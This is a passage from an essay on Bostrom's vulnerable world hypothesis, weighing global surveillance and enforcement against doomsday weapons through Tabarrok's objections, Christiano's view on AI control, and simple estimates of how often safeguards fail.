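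A civilization could in principle make a ban on doomsday weapons permanent and leave all its other laws open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists change except through processes its founders approve of, such as democratic votes. Bostrom's argument requires only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. MacAskill is less sure that lock-in would stop there, because a commitment to a few minimal rules could lead step by step to much more. An institution strong enough to enforce its ban against every army on Earth could also enforce other rules, so the limit on its powers would have to be as durable as the ban.

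### The case against a global surveillance state

Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. He observes that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's. Bostrom's surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, and at least 15 percent of humanity might bitterly resent it. If it killed its opponents, it could cause the devastation it was meant to prevent.

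Some of Tabarrok's other objections would lose their force at technological maturity. He expects the state to hold back harmless inventions because new industries would threaten its power, but a civilization that has invented nearly everything has little left to hold back. He also expects the state to search for new weapons to use against rebels. At maturity there would be none to find, though the state would still have all the old ones. Bostrom suggests that a global institution that disarmed every country might keep some nuclear weapons in case one of them tried to rearm.

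The political objections would remain. Tabarrok notes that governments worsen many problems they have the power to solve, for example by subsidizing fossil fuels. They do so because a few people gain a lot from the subsidies while everyone else loses only a little. He thinks a world government would be more prone to this, since it could spread the cost over billions of people and a single vote would matter even less. Any group with narrow aims would try to capture it, and no rival state would be left to resist. A mature civilization would presumably know the best constitution, but the people in power might not want to adopt it.

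Bostrom acknowledges many of these dangers, including that a captured world government could end political progress. He hopes that design can reduce them. For example, a surveillance system might work only with permission from several independent organizations, and give each official only the information they needed. Mature technology would make such controls as reliable as possible, but the organizations would still have to be independent, because a ruler who controlled them all could give every permission himself.

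Tabarrok accepts that international treaties and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate steps of this kind could reduce risk with few drawbacks. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether such steps would be enough. They might be if the worst weapons always required a large factory, but probably not if mature technology still allowed one person to kill billions.

### Lasting until maturity

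A civilization would need safeguards long before invention stopped. If a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of failing for good in any year, it has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years but only a 13 percent chance of lasting 200. A civilization whose institutions collapsed before invention stopped would not benefit from the list of threats becoming fixed.

Safeguards built before maturity are also harder to design, because people must be able to revise them as new dangers appear, and a safeguard that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. A government that halted research to avoid this problem would leave civilization short of maturity and without defenses that further research might have produced.

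Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly off until a threat appears. He concedes that this would create a "turnkey totalitarianism" for anyone who later seized control. But a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a panic, so it could reduce the risk of tyranny as well as increase it.

Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, considers how long a technical solution to one danger can postpone the need for global coordination. His example is AI that people cannot control. He accepts that solving this problem would only be "delaying the inevitable", because a society that could not stop somebody from building a disastrous AI system would face the same difficulty with the next destructive technology. If people already coordinated well enough, they would be safe even if building such a system destroyed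 the world at once, because nobody would build it.

Christiano still thinks that work on controlling AI is very valuable. Delay gives people more time to organize, and AI systems that do what people want could help them reach and enforce agreements. The same systems could also speed up the invention of weapons, so it isn't clear that people would learn to coordinate before those weapons appeared. Christiano's argument also applies to technological maturity. An end to invention would limit the number of destructive technologies that people had to handle, but they would still have to organize to handle them.

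### Whether a guarded danger is still a vulnerability

In Bostrom's terms, a civilization that survives through enforcement is stabilized, but its vulnerability remains. If "easy nukes" existed and the police stopped every bomber, anyone could still destroy a city if policing later failed.

The difference between guarding against a danger and closing the vulnerability is partly a matter of degree, because technical defenses also need upkeep, such as replacing air filters and manufacturing vaccines. But installed filters keep working for a while after a government falls, and many people can maintain them separately. Policing protects people only while officers or machines are doing it, and a single revolution could end it everywhere at once.

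The first of the three claims about maturity, that dangerous discoveries have stopped, could be true of such a civilization whether or not its institutions were any good. The second, that defenses have caught up, depends on whether institutions count as defenses. Bostrom's broad definition of technology includes institutions, so under that definition a perfect police force would count. The third, that the remaining risk is low enough for lasting survival, depends on how often enforcement fails and how quickly disaster follows, whichever definition is used.

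Suppose that enforcement breaks down once every thousand years on average and takes ten years to restore, so that civilization is unguarded about 1 percent of the time. If the danger is a weapon that has a 0.1 percent chance of being fatal in each unguarded year, the overall risk is only about one in 100,000 a year. But with "easy nukes", which would devastate civilization within months, almost every breakdown would be a disaster, so disasters would happen about once every thousand years. Adding a second safeguard with the same breakdown rate and recovery time would increase the average time between disasters to about 50,000 years, but only if the two fail independently.
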